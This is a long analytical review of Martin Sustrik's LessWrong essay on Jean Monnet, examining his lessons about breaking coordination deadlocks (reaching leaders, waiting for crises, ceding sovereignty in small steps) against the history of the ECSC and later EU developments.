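# Martin Sustrik's essay "Jean Monnet: The Guerilla Bureaucrat"

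## The essay, its author and the problem it addresses

*Jean Monnet: The Guerilla Bureaucrat* is an essay by Martin Sustrik, a Slovak programmer and blogger who lives in Zurich. It was published on 20 March 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members write about reasoning, decision-making and cooperation. It is about Jean Monnet (1888–1979), a French cognac merchant who became one of the founders of what is now the European Union. Monnet never held elected office, but in 1950 he and a small team drafted the plan by which six states placed their coal and steel industries under an authority whose decisions bound them all. The resulting organisation, the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), started work in 1952 and later grew into the European Union. Sustrik asks how Monnet got governments to give up part of their sovereignty, meaning their power to decide for themselves and to veto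 joint decisions, and what this teaches about breaking deadlocks in general.

### From molecules to ministers

Sustrik writes networking software. FOSDEM (2019), a Brussels conference for open-source developers, listed him among its speakers as the original author of the programming libraries ZeroMQ, nanomsg and libdill. ZeroMQ carries messages between applications. Sustrik's book chapter on its design, *ZeroMQ*, compares it to instant messaging with no human at either end to step in when something breaks.

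His interest in cooperation between people also has other sources. In forum comments, Sustrik has mentioned living through the fall of communism, and he remembers the attitude that went with the system: obey outwardly, play dumb, steal a little and quietly sabotage things. Sustrik's *Anti-social Punishment* opens with a character familiar from Slovak conversation, the villager who sits in the pub, complains about everything and gets in the way of anyone who tries to improve things. Sustrik had always thought this character was a silly caricature, because in game theory it makes no sense to obstruct somebody who is helping you for free.

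By 2021 Sustrik had written about coordination from the perspectives of biology, economics, sociology and political science. The biology is the most abstract. His *Coordination Problems in Evolution* starts with a puzzle about early life. A self-copying RNA molecule longer than about 100 bases makes too many copying errors to survive. An enzyme would reduce the errors, but only a much longer molecule could carry the code for one. The chemist Manfred Eigen proposed a solution in which several short molecules help one another, with A speeding up the copying of B, B that of C, and C that of A. But a mutant that receives help and gives little in return can still multiply, and enough of these free riders stall the cycle. One remedy is a membrane that makes the molecules inside it copy together or not at all. Sustrik wrote that he was looking for the most general patterns of solving coordination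 problems, and he doubted that those had changed much since his main source, a book published in 1995.

Sustrik presents the Monnet essay as a turn from theory to practice. That is fair, though he had written about practice before. He had introduced the evolution series as a break from earlier posts about the messy problems of real people.

### What a coordination problem is

A coordination problem is a situation in which all parties would gain by acting together, but none gains by moving alone. Suppose everybody in a city buys and sells second-hand goods through one mediocre website, and a better site opens. Everyone would be better off if they all switched on the same day, but anyone who switches first finds nobody to trade with, so everyone stays. The city is in an inadequate equilibrium, a bad state that persists because no single actor can improve it by changing its own behaviour. Scolding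 the users would not help, because none of them is being foolish or malicious.

Both the term and the example come from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*. MIRI (2017), the research institute where Yudkowsky works, presented it in *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* as a book about where a society will or won't succeed at things that people widely want. Yudkowsky sorts the causes of failure into three kinds: decision-makers who do not benefit from deciding well, people who cannot obtain or trust information that others hold, and systems stuck in a bad equilibrium. Sustrik adopts the third and uses the phrase without defining it, as something his readers already know. One reader had earlier described his evolution essay as an extension of Yudkowsky's framework.

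Yudkowsky reserves the word "inadequate" for cases where a better state exists that would also be stable once people reached it. A move to a better website qualifies because nobody would want to go back, but the prisoner's dilemma does not. Two prisoners do best jointly if both keep silent, but each does better by betraying the other, so their silence will not last unless something enforces it. Sustrik uses the two cases interchangeably, but the difference matters for Monnet. If the states of Europe had faced only the website problem, they could have solved it by all switching at once. If each faced a standing temptation to break the agreement, they needed an institution able to hold them to it, which is the kind Monnet proposed.

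### Monnet's career

The essay opens in 1914, moves to the ECSC's offices in the 1950s, returns to June 1940, goes on to the Korean War, goes back to wartime Washington and then to the League of Nations, and ends with coal and steel. For readers new to Monnet, the outline below puts the events in order, combining Sustrik's dates with those in Iordache (2026), in *Jean Monnet – The Apolitical Founder of the European Community Project*, in a November 1978 review of Monnet's memoirs in The New York Review of Books, and in Lieberherr (2026), in *Three Stories of War & Peace*.

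- Before 1914: leaves school at sixteen and sells his father's cognac abroad, in Winnipeg and Chicago among other places.
- 1914–1918: talks his way to the French prime minister, then works in London on pooling Allied shipping and supplies.
- From 1919: serves in Geneva as deputy secretary-general of the League of Nations, the organisation that states founded after the First World War to keep the peace.
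- 1930s: works as an international banker, with spells in Shanghai and New York.
- 1939–1940: sets up a Franco-British supply council on the model of the earlier war.
- From 1940: presses the American government in Washington to raise arms production.
- From 1946: heads the French planning commission, which brings government and industry together to set national production goals.
- 1952–1955: presides over the High Authority, the ECSC's executive, as its first president.
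- From 1955 to the mid-1970s: runs the Action Committee for the United States of Europe, a lobby of party and trade-union leaders.
- 1976: publishes his memoirs, from which Sustrik takes most of his quotations.

Sustrik's omission of the planning commission is a real gap, since the reviewer in The New York Review of Books considered it Monnet's most durable project. The commission was a coordination effort inside one country, where Monnet coaxed industrialists, trade unionists and civil servants towards agreement over spartan lunches. Including it would have let Sustrik test his lessons on a case in which no state had to give anything up.

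### Why "guerilla bureaucrat"

Sustrik never explains his title, but its meaning is easy to infer. Monnet resembled a guerilla because he had no party, voters or ministry career behind him, and he relied on the methods of a bureaucrat. Sustrik describes him working in the background on dull technical tasks, hanging around politicians and showing them his balance sheets. *Fortune* magazine couldn't find a proper title for him and introduced him as "Monsieur Jean Monnet of Cognac".

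"Guerilla" describes Monnet better than "bureaucrat" does. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books placed him outside all the usual networks of influence in France. He was not a career civil servant, and he usually tried to keep civil servants out of his talks with political leaders because he thought them hopelessly set in their ways. The same reviewer noted that Monnet had no special training in economics or administration and was notorious for muddling his statistics. Iordache quotes the economist Pierre Uri, one of Monnet's main collaborators, who thought Monnet got a little lost in numbers and called him a politician. The experts Monnet gathered around him presumably did much of the technical work, while he supplied the proposal and the persuasion.

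"Outside the hierarchy" describes how Monnet got into office, but he did not stay an outsider. His posts at the planning commission and the High Authority were high offices, and by Iordache's account he toyed with running for president of France in late 1945.

### Draghi's Monnet and Sustrik's

Sustrik borrows the phrase "the Monnet method" from Mario Draghi. Draghi was president of the European Central Bank when he used it and Italian prime minister by the time Sustrik wrote. In *The Monnet method*, a speech given in Lausanne on receiving a medal from the Jean Monnet foundation there, Draghi (2017) found four things of lasting value in Monnet's approach.

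The first was effectiveness. Monnet wanted governments to regain the ability to provide security and prosperity, and he judged sovereignty by what it could achieve. Common institutions with majority rule could pool resources and act in the common interest, where cooperation between separate governments had failed. The second was subsidiarity, the rule that a union should do only what its members cannot do alone. In practice, Monnet started in a limited but decisive area. The third was a sense of direction, so that each small step led towards political union. The fourth was democratic backing. According to Draghi, Monnet insisted from the start that an assembly and a court should oversee the new executive, and he wanted the institutions to have the transparency of "a house of glass".

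Sustrik's lessons closely match Draghi's first two. He too blames the veto for the weakness of the League of Nations, and his "little steps", handing over sovereignty in one limited area at a time, are what Draghi calls subsidiarity. On direction, he says only that economic cooperation tends to spread by itself once it has begun. He leaves out the democratic element, discussing accountability only to explain why officials are loyal to one group or another, and not how citizens might control the new authority. He instead adds lessons that Draghi does not raise: going straight to the most powerful person, waiting for a crisis, and requiring countries to accept shared authority before they can join the talks.

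Draghi was defending an existing union that had to keep its citizens' consent, while Sustrik asks how someone without office can break a deadlock. Sustrik's silence may reflect the early history more accurately than Draghi's praise. The Schuman Declaration of May 1950, the French proposal that led to the ECSC, mentions no assembly, and Monnet did not at first consider one a priority. Sustrik's *EU explained in 10 minutes* (2025) calls the assembly that emerged "completely toothless" and notes that national parliaments chose its members. Iordache reports the criticism that Monnet's way of working confined the European project to a small circle of decision-makers.

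The omission, however, makes the essay much less useful as practical advice. Monnet's treaties needed the consent of national parliaments, and in August 1954, as Lieberherr recounts, the French parliament blocked his plan for a European army after four of the six states had ratified it. Anyone who copies Monnet and thinks only about the people at the top will face the same obstacle.

Draghi has since changed his emphasis. In *The Foundations of New Europe*, Draghi (2026) argues for "pragmatic federalism", which means taking the steps that are possible now, with willing partners, while keeping full federation as the goal. He does not name Monnet there, and he no longer discusses democratic control.

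### A method that Monnet would not write down

Monnet would have been wary of both lists. He wrote in his memoirs that he could have set out practical maxims, but that he distrusted general ideas and never let them draw him far from practical things. Instead, he described events and what he had learned from them, hoping this would be useful "beyond the experience of one individual".

Sustrik takes this to be the core of the approach, not modesty. He argues that an equilibrium consists of people acting on what they expect from one another. They have already taken any expected move into account, so it helps the equilibrium persist. Only an unexpected move can break it, and a person who follows a fixed method is predictable. He concludes that a reformer should not have a fixed method.

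This is Sustrik's theory, not Monnet's. Monnet's stated reason was a distrust of abstraction, which has nothing to do with surprise. Sustrik also claims too much. Surprise is useless in the case of the two websites, because people will move only if they confidently expect the others to move on the same day. They need an announcement that everybody believes. Yudkowsky makes this point when he writes about the trust that joint action requires. Surprise helps when somebody benefits from the status quo and would block a change they saw coming. Officials guarding their own ministries fit that description, and Monnet did go around them. But the ECSC talks began predictably, with a condition stated openly and in writing to every government invited.

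Monnet's refusal was also only partial. Draghi opened his speech with a passage from 1974 in which Monnet said that Europe's problems had changed since 1950 but the method had not. That method was to transfer power to common institutions, decide by majority and look for common solutions. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the memoirs full of small sermons on how to get people to agree and on the value of patience. For Christmas 2025, António Costa, the president of the European Council, sent the book to the heads of the EU's governments, who meet there. Lieberherr reports that Costa's note recommended three chapters as "a true manual".

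So Monnet was willing to say what kind of institution states should build, but he would not lay down rules for getting them to agree to it, such as whom to see, when, and with what proposal. Sustrik's essay is mostly about how to get that agreement, where general lessons are hardest to defend. His lessons are easier to defend as descriptions of the openings Monnet looked for, each tied to an episode, than when he turns them into orders. His advice to "always speak to the most powerful person around" is the kind of practical maxim Monnet declined to write.

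### Reception on LessWrong

LessWrong's moderators curated the essay, selecting it for a wider readership. The moderator who wrote the curation notice found the essay's main points surprisingly simple, but valued the practical mindset and did not think anyone had really covered it on the forum before. The moderator also complained that Sustrik gave only part of the history of many important events and jumped between them, which made it hard to work out how old Monnet was at each point and how the events fitted together. Another complaint was that many quotations had no link or footnote to the original. The moderator granted that fixing all this would take a lot of work and might bloat the text.

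Sustrik agreed that the article was a mess. He blamed the messy events and the topic, which seemed to him under-researched. He knew of no official narrative of the EU's early history and thought the public had forgotten the dark years from 1945 to 1950, though he acknowledged that schools in the West might have taught more about them than his own in the Eastern bloc.

The excuse is only partly valid. The sources are scattered across several languages, but scholars have not neglected Monnet. Iordache refers to many studies of him, friendly and hostile, and draws on biographies and monographs that were in print long before 2021. The main drawback of Sustrik's choice of material is that he relies mostly on Monnet's own account of what Monnet did, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books had already found omissions in the memoirs. For instance, Monnet presented the French plan as a leap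 in the dark without mentioning the studies of postwar investment that his commission had inherited from the wartime Vichy government.

The essay still did well in LessWrong's yearly vote, in which users look back at older posts and judge which have lasted. According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023), 238 people voted, and 149 of the 452 nominated posts received at least one written review and entered the final ranking. Sustrik's essay came 52nd (number 51 in a list that starts at 0) and received an honorable mention, which came with $100. The only reviewer on the essay's page gives it +9 and calls it "a canonical example of how to effect political change", shockingly different from the usual story of joining an institution and climbing it for scraps of power. The reviewer also praises it as a true account, but doesn't check it against any other source.

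## Reaching people in power and waiting for a crisis

Sustrik's first lesson is about whom to talk to. The young Monnet went straight to the prime minister, although common sense would have had someone with his ambitions take a humble job at the French foreign ministry and slowly work his way up. To explain why this worked, Sustrik quotes two passages from Monnet's memoirs. In one, Monnet writes that governments struggle to change the state of affairs they have a duty to administer. Ministers may want change, but they have to answer to parliament, and their officials "want to keep everything just so". In the other, he writes that when the critical moment comes, men at the top are glad to hear of a way out of their difficulties. If they have no ideas of their own, they will accept someone else's, provided they can present them as theirs, because they carry the risk and need the credit.

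Sustrik argues that officials defend the existing arrangement and only their superiors can overrule them. In a crisis, those superiors have a reason to do so but no plan, so an outsider can bring them a finished one and let them take the credit.

Sustrik shortens this to the advice to always speak to the most powerful person around. That drops Monnet's condition about the critical moment, though Sustrik brings it back in his second lesson. He also doesn't explain why a leader would believe a stranger. A LessWrong commenter raised this problem, drawing on an interview with a senior White House official. As the commenter understood it, leaders in government could get a good deal done, but they could rarely work out whom to trust. Once someone they trusted brought them a concrete plan, they gladly put their resources behind it. If that is right, an outsider needs the leader's trust as well as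 a plan.

### The meeting with Viviani

In September 1914 the French government had fled to Bordeaux, and the Allies had only just stopped the German advance at the Marne. France had lost much of its coal and steel and depended on foreign ships, while the Allies competed with each other for cargoes. Monnet, whom the army had rejected because of a kidney disease, thought France and Britain were fighting separate wars. In a recorded conversation, Fonds Jean Monnet's *Interview de Jean et Silvia Monnet par Georges Suffert*, he recalled that when he told his father this, his father thought he was mad, since the governments must have thought of it already. Fernand Benon, a lawyer and family friend in Cognac, took him more seriously. Benon knew the prime minister, René Viviani, and arranged a meeting.

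By Monnet's account, he told Viviani that shipping costs had driven up the price of oats. He proposed joint bodies that would estimate the Allies' combined resources, allocate them and divide the costs. Viviani answered that machinery for cooperation already existed and that he had been told it worked well. Monnet called it a communications system that made no decisions. Viviani then asked how two governments and two sovereign parliaments could ever decide together. Monnet said the British would agree if the French appealed to their loyalty and played fair. Viviani told him to try, and sent him to Alexandre Millerand, the minister of war.

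Sustrik describes Monnet as "a random nobody" whose far-fetched proposals people in power nonetheless accept. Monaco (2020), in *Transatlantic Brokers*, a doctoral thesis on Monnet's networks, finds it hard to believe that an unknown cognac seller could suddenly win over Prime Minister Viviani and be sent on to the war minister. Monnet was also an agent of the Hudson's Bay Company, which moved goods throughout the British Empire, and he could bring France badly needed supplies. The company's vice-chairman later credited him with suggesting, as early as August 1914, that it buy civilian goods for the French government. If so, Monnet had started work before he met Viviani.

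Monaco is inferring Viviani's motives, but what happened next supports the inference. On 9 October 1914 the government signed a contract making the company its sole supplier of food, raw materials and any other goods it requested, at a commission of one per cent. Viviani put the joint body aside. A commission did open in London, but it was mainly British and had the narrower job of stopping the Allies from bidding up prices against each other. When Monnet's interviewer wondered what the British had made of a young man holding a piece of paper, Monnet pointed out that he had come with a senior official, Controller-General Mauclair.

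The Wheat Executive, a joint body of the kind Monnet had described, was set up only in November 1916, twenty-six months after the meeting, when German submarines were sinking so many ships that wheat was running short. It had one member each from France, Britain and Italy. It assessed what each country needed, bought the grain and shipped it, and it could act without the governments' unanimous agreement. An agreement on shipping as a whole followed a year later and led to the Allied Maritime Transport Council. Monnet was one of the four officials who ran the Council's executive. By the end of the war, according to the figures Monaco cites, the system controlled 90 per cent of the world's sea-going tonnage.

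So the story supports Sustrik's lesson about crises better than his lesson about reaching people in power. The prime minister listened to Monnet in 1914, and Monnet got a supply contract, but he didn't get his joint institutions until ships ran out.

### Going past officials, or working with them

Most of the people who made the later bodies possible worked below the top level of government. Étienne Clémentel, who took over a large ministry covering commerce and the merchant fleet in late 1915, made Monnet his chief of staff. Monaco describes this as the first of many relationships in the second tier of government that made Monnet effective. Arthur Salter, the British official responsible for shipping, joined Clémentel in pressing a reluctant British government to sign the 1917 agreement. On Sustrik's argument, someone like Salter ought to have been defending the existing arrangement.

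Monnet also needed protection, because Louis Loucheur, the armaments minister, blamed him for the shortages and wanted him sent to the front. In the Fonds Jean Monnet interview, Monnet's account focuses on his dealings with Georges Clemenceau, the new prime minister, who received him icily, listened to his explanation and later ordered him back to London. Clemenceau made the ministers who had blamed Monnet sign the order. Monaco, following the biographer François Duchêne, adds that saving Monnet took all of Clémentel's influence.

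Sustrik tells reformers to build social networks while they wait for a crisis, but he gives this only half a sentence. He emphasizes going past officials, and a reader could easily conclude that officials are merely in the way. Duchêne, who worked for Monnet, described networks of people "powerful and not so powerful" whom Monnet could call on when he needed them. Salter thought this kind of work was possible only with personal trust and long association. Such relationships are hard to copy, and Monaco notes that governments and parliaments distrusted bodies that relied on private understandings.

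### Viviani's sons

Sustrik also concludes from the meeting that people respond to things that institutions do not. Monnet writes in his memoirs that Benon told him on the way out that Viviani had learned that morning that his two sons had died at the Marne. Sustrik wonders whether grief made the prime minister more willing to ignore business as usual and back a young man with an odd proposal.

The detail is probably wrong. The Archives départementales de la Creuse (2014), in *Exposition René Viviani*, a biographical exhibition from the area he represented in parliament, mention the death of one of his stepsons in the war, which affected him badly, and give no date for it. Monnet repeated the "two sons" in the interview, but that is the same witness a second time. His memory for this period was not exact. Asked how old he had been, he offered twenty-five, then perhaps thirty, then twenty-six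 or twenty-eight, and he had to correct his own account of when he first raised the idea with his father. (He was 25. Sustrik makes him 26, an age he reached that November.)

Viviani may well have been bereaved around that time, and Monnet could have misheard or misremembered the number, but nothing connects the loss with the decision. In the interview, Monnet mentions the loss and immediately calls Viviani very courageous, so he seems to have told the story as a tribute to Viviani's composure. A simpler explanation is that Viviani saw Monnet because he knew Benon, and referred him to Millerand because Millerand was the minister who needed supplies.

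Sustrik's general point may still be true, but the Viviani meeting adds very little support for it. His other evidence is that some of the Coal and Steel Community's staff had fought on opposite sides and became friends.

### The union offer of June 1940

Sustrik's second lesson is that even the most powerful person will usually break with routine only in a crisis, so a reformer should make contacts and prepare solutions beforehand. Another reader of the essay was reminded of the economist Milton Friedman, who held that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas lying around. Friedman saw his job as keeping alternatives alive until "the politically impossible becomes the politically inevitable". His approach allows a reformer to wait for somebody to take up the ideas, whereas Monnet took his directly to people in power.

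By 16 June 1940, when France was days from surrender, Monnet had persuaded Churchill and Charles de Gaulle, then a junior French minister, to support a complete union of their two countries. The declaration promised common citizenship, joint bodies for defence, foreign, financial and economic policy, and a formal association of the two parliaments. A single cabinet would command all British and French forces during the war. As Sustrik points out, neither man was a natural supporter, and only the prospect of a French armistice made them consider the union. Churchill thought European integration was for the continent, with Britain as a friendly observer, and de Gaulle later did more than anybody to obstruct it.

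This is good evidence that a crisis can change minds, as it did in London, but French prime minister Paul Reynaud's cabinet in Bordeaux did not take up the offer. Reynaud resigned that evening, his successor Philippe Pétain asked Germany for terms, and France signed the armistice on 22 June. Sustrik says only that a planned meeting between the two sides unfortunately never took place.

The failure was more than bad luck. By mid-June, the French ministers who wanted an armistice believed that France would gain by acting alone, so this was no longer a coordination problem. The defeat had made union attractive to Churchill, but it had also made them want to leave the war separately. The episode also exposes a weakness in the first lesson, since the most powerful person in France was out of office within hours.

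### The European Defence Community

Monnet's second failure was the plan for a common European army. When the Korean War broke out in 1950, Western governments feared a similar attack in Europe and wanted West German soldiers, but France and the Benelux countries dreaded a new German army. Monnet proposed putting the Germans in a European army from the start, so that the first soldier to bear arms in Germany would be a European one. In August 1954, the French parliament rejected the treaty to create this army. Sustrik attributes the rejection to timing, because the war in Korea was over by then and the opportunity had passed.

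Timing surely played a part, but Belgium and Luxembourg completed their ratification in the spring of 1954, well after the Korean armistice of July 1953. If the end of the war had removed the need for the treaty, their parliaments should have lost interest too.

Another explanation is that defence is the field states are least likely to integrate, as Techau, a former German defence ministry official, argues in his mid-2025 essay *The Future of European Integration*. Defence, he writes, is the oldest duty of the state and closely tied to national identity, and sharing it would require trust in questions of life and death. NATO also gives most EU members a solution that leaves each of them with a veto. Techau is writing about today's EU, but his argument fits 1954 well. West Germany joined NATO the following year, so the Allies got their German soldiers without the supranational army. Governments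 in a crisis need some solution, but they will prefer one that lets them give up less sovereignty if they can find it.

### Keynes on American aircraft

Sustrik concedes that the union offer may not be the best illustration of his principle, since it failed, so he adds a success from Monnet's wartime years in Washington. He quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who recalls that Roosevelt was given an aircraft programme that all the American experts thought would require a miracle. Monnet "was bold enough to find it inadequate", and the president came to agree. Keynes says the decision may well have shortened the war by a whole year.

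Sustrik gives no specific source for the remark. It seems to have reached print second-hand, through Emmanuel Monick, a French financial official who said Keynes had made it to him. It is therefore a compliment made in conversation, and the year is Keynes's guess. Others besides Monnet also pressed for more, including Lord Beaverbrook, Churchill's minister of supply, who urged Roosevelt to set higher targets in the weeks after Pearl Harbor.

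Monnet's influence in Washington was probably real, but the case proves little about coordination problems because Roosevelt could raise a production target on his own authority. He didn't need other governments to act with him or any parliament to give something up.

### What the failures show about a gamble

Sustrik admits that the method is not guaranteed to work. He calls it a gamble that you can win only by trying over and over again. On this view, a single failure is not evidence against the method, and failures are mainly useful for showing which conditions were missing.

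Sustrik leaves out an earlier case. In a telegram of 25 November 1918, two weeks after the armistice, Monnet wrote that keeping the inter-Allied arrangements was vital for France, and Monaco describes how he failed to convince the government. The shipping council met for the last time in March 1919. The institutions disappeared once the emergency was over, even though they had worked and the people running them wanted to continue. This is the strongest support in Monnet's early career for the view that crises matter. It also means that a reformer who uses a crisis to create an institution has to make it permanent before the crisis ends. Sustrik pays too little attention to this problem.

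A gamble is also worth repeating only if failure does little harm. Britain and France lost almost nothing when the 1940 offer failed, because France was falling anyway. But the army plan occupied six governments for nearly four years before it failed.

### Would it have happened without him?

An obvious objection is that Monnet is a selected example, since people write essays about him because he later helped found the European Union and ignore the merchants whose proposals to a minister in 1914 came to nothing. Bonin's *Bordeaux, capital of the industrial mobilization (September 20, 1914)* describes a meeting in the same city and month as Monnet's, at which Millerand, senior officers and business leaders worked out how to convert industry to war production. Outsiders with proposals were evidently welcome in Bordeaux that September, so Monnet's reception is weaker evidence of his boldness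 than Sustrik supposes.

Monnet's career includes failures as well as successes, which allows some comparison, since the man and his methods stayed roughly the same. His approach got a wheat board in 1916 and nothing in 1919. This suggests that circumstances mattered more than technique, though it doesn't show how often other people would succeed with the same approach.

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik goes further. He studied the major bargains of the European Community from the 1950s to the 1990s and concluded that go-betweens from international institutions seldom changed the outcome. The main exception was the single-market agreement of the 1980s. Usually they came late or duplicated what governments were already doing. He argues that ideas and information are easy to get, and that a government that stands to gain from an agreement can find a proposal without outside help. Monnet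 believed the opposite, and told his interviewer that simple ideas are rare in difficult moments.

The First World War gives Moravcsik a good deal of support. The idea of joint supply reached the prime minister in 1914, and shortages later got governments to act on it. But somebody still had to design a body that could decide without unanimity, and governments left to themselves usually keep their vetoes. Moravcsik's evidence also comes from officials of established institutions, who faced governments with large staffs and years of practice at negotiating with one another. Monnet did his best work before those institutions existed, usually on behalf of a national government. Go-betweens probably matter more when no routine for cooperation exists yet, though a few episodes from one life cannot establish that.

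### Recent crises

*Jean Monnet was wrong* (Buti and Messori, 2025) challenges the second lesson most directly. It attributes to Monnet the prediction that crises would inevitably push Europe towards deeper integration, and argues that integration has stalled since 2021. Part of its explanation is that the EU's response depends on the kind of shock. The pandemic came from outside and hit every member, and the EU responded with a joint recovery fund, NextGenerationEU. The debt crisis of the 2010s began with Greece's falsified accounts and hit countries unequally, so the EU responded with stricter rules for national budgets, until the threat of a eurozone collapse forced progress on a banking union.

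By that reasoning, Russia's war and the second Trump administration should have brought Europe together, since no member state caused them and they threaten all. Buti and Messori admit that their explanation is less convincing here. They blame governments' differing views of the risks and a nationalist turn in domestic politics, and conclude that "economic necessity does not equate to political feasibility". Techau is more sceptical, even of the successful responses. He argues that governments let the EU act when a danger looks overwhelming, but that the measures are mostly temporary and don't change who has the power to decide.

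This weakens Sustrik's practical advice but doesn't refute him, since he says only that a crisis is often needed, not that one is enough. Draghi and Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, had written detailed reports on Europe's competitiveness and its single market. Their plans were ready in the middle of a crisis, and both men could reach people in power without the family lawyer's introduction that Monnet had needed. According to Buti and Messori, the reports led to a set of promising initiatives without common funding.

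One LessWrong commenter worried that politicians now call nearly everything a crisis, which may make it harder for governments to recognise a real one. For a period like this, Buti and Messori recommend that Europe "play the plumber", with the European Commission using its existing powers to remove obstacles in the single market and press ahead with banking and financial integration until politics allows something bolder. Their approach relies on officials, whom Sustrik's reformer is supposed to bypass.

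## Giving up sovereignty in one limited area

Even a leader who wants to act in a crisis needs a proposal that other governments will accept. Sustrik thinks many coordination problems, perhaps all of them, get stuck at this step, because the parties never agree on anything if each keeps a veto and never come to the negotiating table if the plan takes it away.

Only the Council of the League of Nations could take decisions, and they had to be unanimous, so any Council member had a veto. Monnet remembered a meeting about the world's raw materials at which the Italian representative pressed for a decision. Lord Balfour, who had looked asleep, settled the question by standing up and saying that the British government was against it, then went back to his doze. The League did deal with disputes over Silesia and Danzig, and it helped save Austria from economic collapse. Monnet thought this was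 possible only because Britain and France wanted to avoid a quarrel and left the League free to look for solutions.

The Pan-European movement had the opposite problem, because its plan would have required states to give up most of their sovereignty at once. Its founder, Count Richard von Coudenhove-Kalergi, wanted a United States of Europe immediately, and won the support of Einstein, Freud and the French prime minister Aristide Briand. Sustrik calls the plan a political non-starter, though he admits he doesn't fully understand what the movement was about.

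The League's successes show that states with vetoes can agree when their interests coincide, so "never" is too strong. The dilemma arises when a decision would hurt one of them. Little steps offer a way around it because states give up the veto in only one area. Monnet had already seen something like this work in the wartime Wheat Executive. Yet he writes that after the war neither he nor anyone else saw pooled sovereignty as a solution to international problems.

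### Why coal and steel

Sustrik lists four conditions for a little step to succeed. The area must be small enough not to frighten anyone away, but important enough to be worth the effort. A crisis must be serious enough to overcome any remaining fear. And the right party must make the proposal at the right time.

Monnet himself came up with the idea of choosing an area both small and important. In his memorandum of 3 May 1950, which made the case for the plan, he called for resolute action on a limited but decisive point, which would gradually change how all the other problems looked. The Schuman Declaration of 9 May, reprinted in Dokumente/Documents (2012), kept the phrase "un point limité, mais décisif".

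Coal and steel fitted the description. They were the most important materials for waging war, so a common market would stop any country from gaining a military advantage just from owning a coalfield. It would also let members watch each other's production and give France fair access to coal from the Ruhr. The plan left taxes, schools and armies alone, but it still frightened some people, including the British government and parts of French industry. Monnet argued sharply with French steelmakers and accused them of submitting false production figures.

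The crisis was less dramatic than Sustrik suggests. He describes the German hunger winter of 1946–47, when people lived on an estimated 1,000 calories a day, though he adds that conditions had improved somewhat by 1950. Monnet was worried about steel because West Germany was asking to raise its output from 11 to 14 million tonnes a year. He predicted that France would refuse, the Americans would insist, and France would eventually give in while its own production stagnated or fell. He expected this to lead to cheap German exports, French demands for protection and a return of the prewar cartels.

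Schuman also had a deadline. Pierre Collowald, a journalist at the time, recalled in an interview for the Robert Schuman Foundation that Schuman had told him of a request from the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, to prepare the next Allied meeting on Germany, which was to open in London on 10 May 1950. Schuman made his Declaration on 9 May, the day before.

All this makes the French sacrifice look smaller and easier to make. France offered to share control of its own coal and steel, and in return gained a say over German industry when it expected to lose the influence it already had. West Germany gave up even less, because the Allies still controlled its steel industry. In May 1951 the British Foreign Office (1951) recommended ending both the limits on German steel production and the international authority that supervised the Ruhr, once the new treaty was working. Sustrik says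 the plan also let the Germans join an international organisation as equals for the first time since the war.

### Adenauer's earlier proposal

To show that the proposer matters, Sustrik says the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had floated a similar idea a few months earlier, and politicians and the press laughed at it. But Adenauer's idea was not very similar. According to CVCE's *Adenauer's plan for a Franco-German union*, he told an American journalist in March 1950 that he wanted a complete political and economic union of France and West Germany, with a single parliament and joint nationality, and that other countries could join later.

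The French authorities dismissed the plan as utopian. The French press added that it had no chance because it depended on the return of the Saar, a coal region that France refused to give back to Germany. De Gaulle was the only French politician who did not disparage the plan.

Adenauer's proposal was too large, came with an unacceptable condition, and came from Germany. It is impossible to tell how much its German origin mattered. The episode is better evidence for starting small, since Adenauer was asking for roughly what Monnet had failed to get in June 1940. But Monnet did believe that the proposer mattered. He wrote that only France could speak and act at that moment, and that the Americans would be more likely to accept a new solution if it came from France.

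The timing also mattered for personal reasons. *The United States and the Schuman Plan*, a 1996 study of French diplomacy, cites Monnet's collaborator Pierre Uri on the role of Bernard Clappier, Schuman's chief aide. Clappier realised that Schuman's career had been undistinguished and that the government was about to fall, which might cost Schuman his job. The plan would either end Schuman's career or save it.

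### American backing and national interest

Sustrik's account of the ECSC leaves out the United States, without which the plan might well have failed. Washington was pressing for German recovery, which made the old French policy of holding Germany down untenable. It also supported Schuman's alternative. The US Department of State's *Memorandum for the President* (1950) passed on Acheson's advice that President Truman praise the proposal at his next press conference.

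The Americans then helped with the treaty itself. Monnet wanted to make German steel companies sell their coal mines so that the Ruhr industrialists could not dominate the new market, and he had to call on John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, for help. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (1996) concludes that the ECSC can be considered the product of a bargain between West Germany and America, not between West Germany and France. That may go too far, since the proposal was French and four other countries had to agree. But any list of conditions drawn from this case should include an outside power that can put pressure on the parties, and most groups stuck in a bad equilibrium don't have one.

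The economic historian Alan Milward challenged the usual story on different grounds. In *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984) and later work, he argued that governments integrated when it served their national interests, and that handing over limited powers strengthened the nation state. On this view, the Schuman Plan protected France's industrial modernisation programme, which relied on German coal and coke.

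Monnet's earlier ideas give Milward some support. According to Su's *Jean Monnet's Grand Design for Europe and its Criticism*, Monnet wrote in August 1943 about a European union with power over tariffs. Two months later he suggested to de Gaulle that the Allies break up Germany and combine the Ruhr, the Saar and the Rhineland with Luxembourg in a new industrial state. All of Europe would exploit the new state's resources, and the state would not have equal rights. Monnet thus considered European unity as one of several solutions to the German problem.

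The ECSC could serve national interests and still solve a coordination problem. But Milward's argument suggests that what each government gained mattered more than how little sovereignty it had to give up.

### From coal to freight rates

Giving up sovereignty in one limited area was meant as a first step. Sustrik argues that economic cooperation naturally expands, and uses freight rates as his example. Suppose that France and Germany open their coal markets to each other, but each railway charges more to carry foreign coal. This restores the unfair advantage, and only a common transport policy can remove it. This happened in practice. Monnet describes a German and a French official who admitted to each other how their railways had manipulated freight rates, and then spent months undoing the damage together.

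The political scientist Ernst Haas, who studied the ECSC in the 1950s, called this process "spillover". Integration in one sector creates problems that governments can solve only by integrating related sectors, and the businesses, unions and officials who benefit begin to press for more integration. Monnet's American friend George Ball wrote that Monnet saw how awkward it was to single out coal and steel, and expected this to push governments to pool other industries too.

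Su warns against attributing Haas's theory to Monnet. Monnet didn't think spillover was automatic, and insisted that it needed common institutions and rules to organise it. He was also willing to skip steps, proposing a European army only months after the Schuman Plan, long before economic integration could have created the conditions for it.

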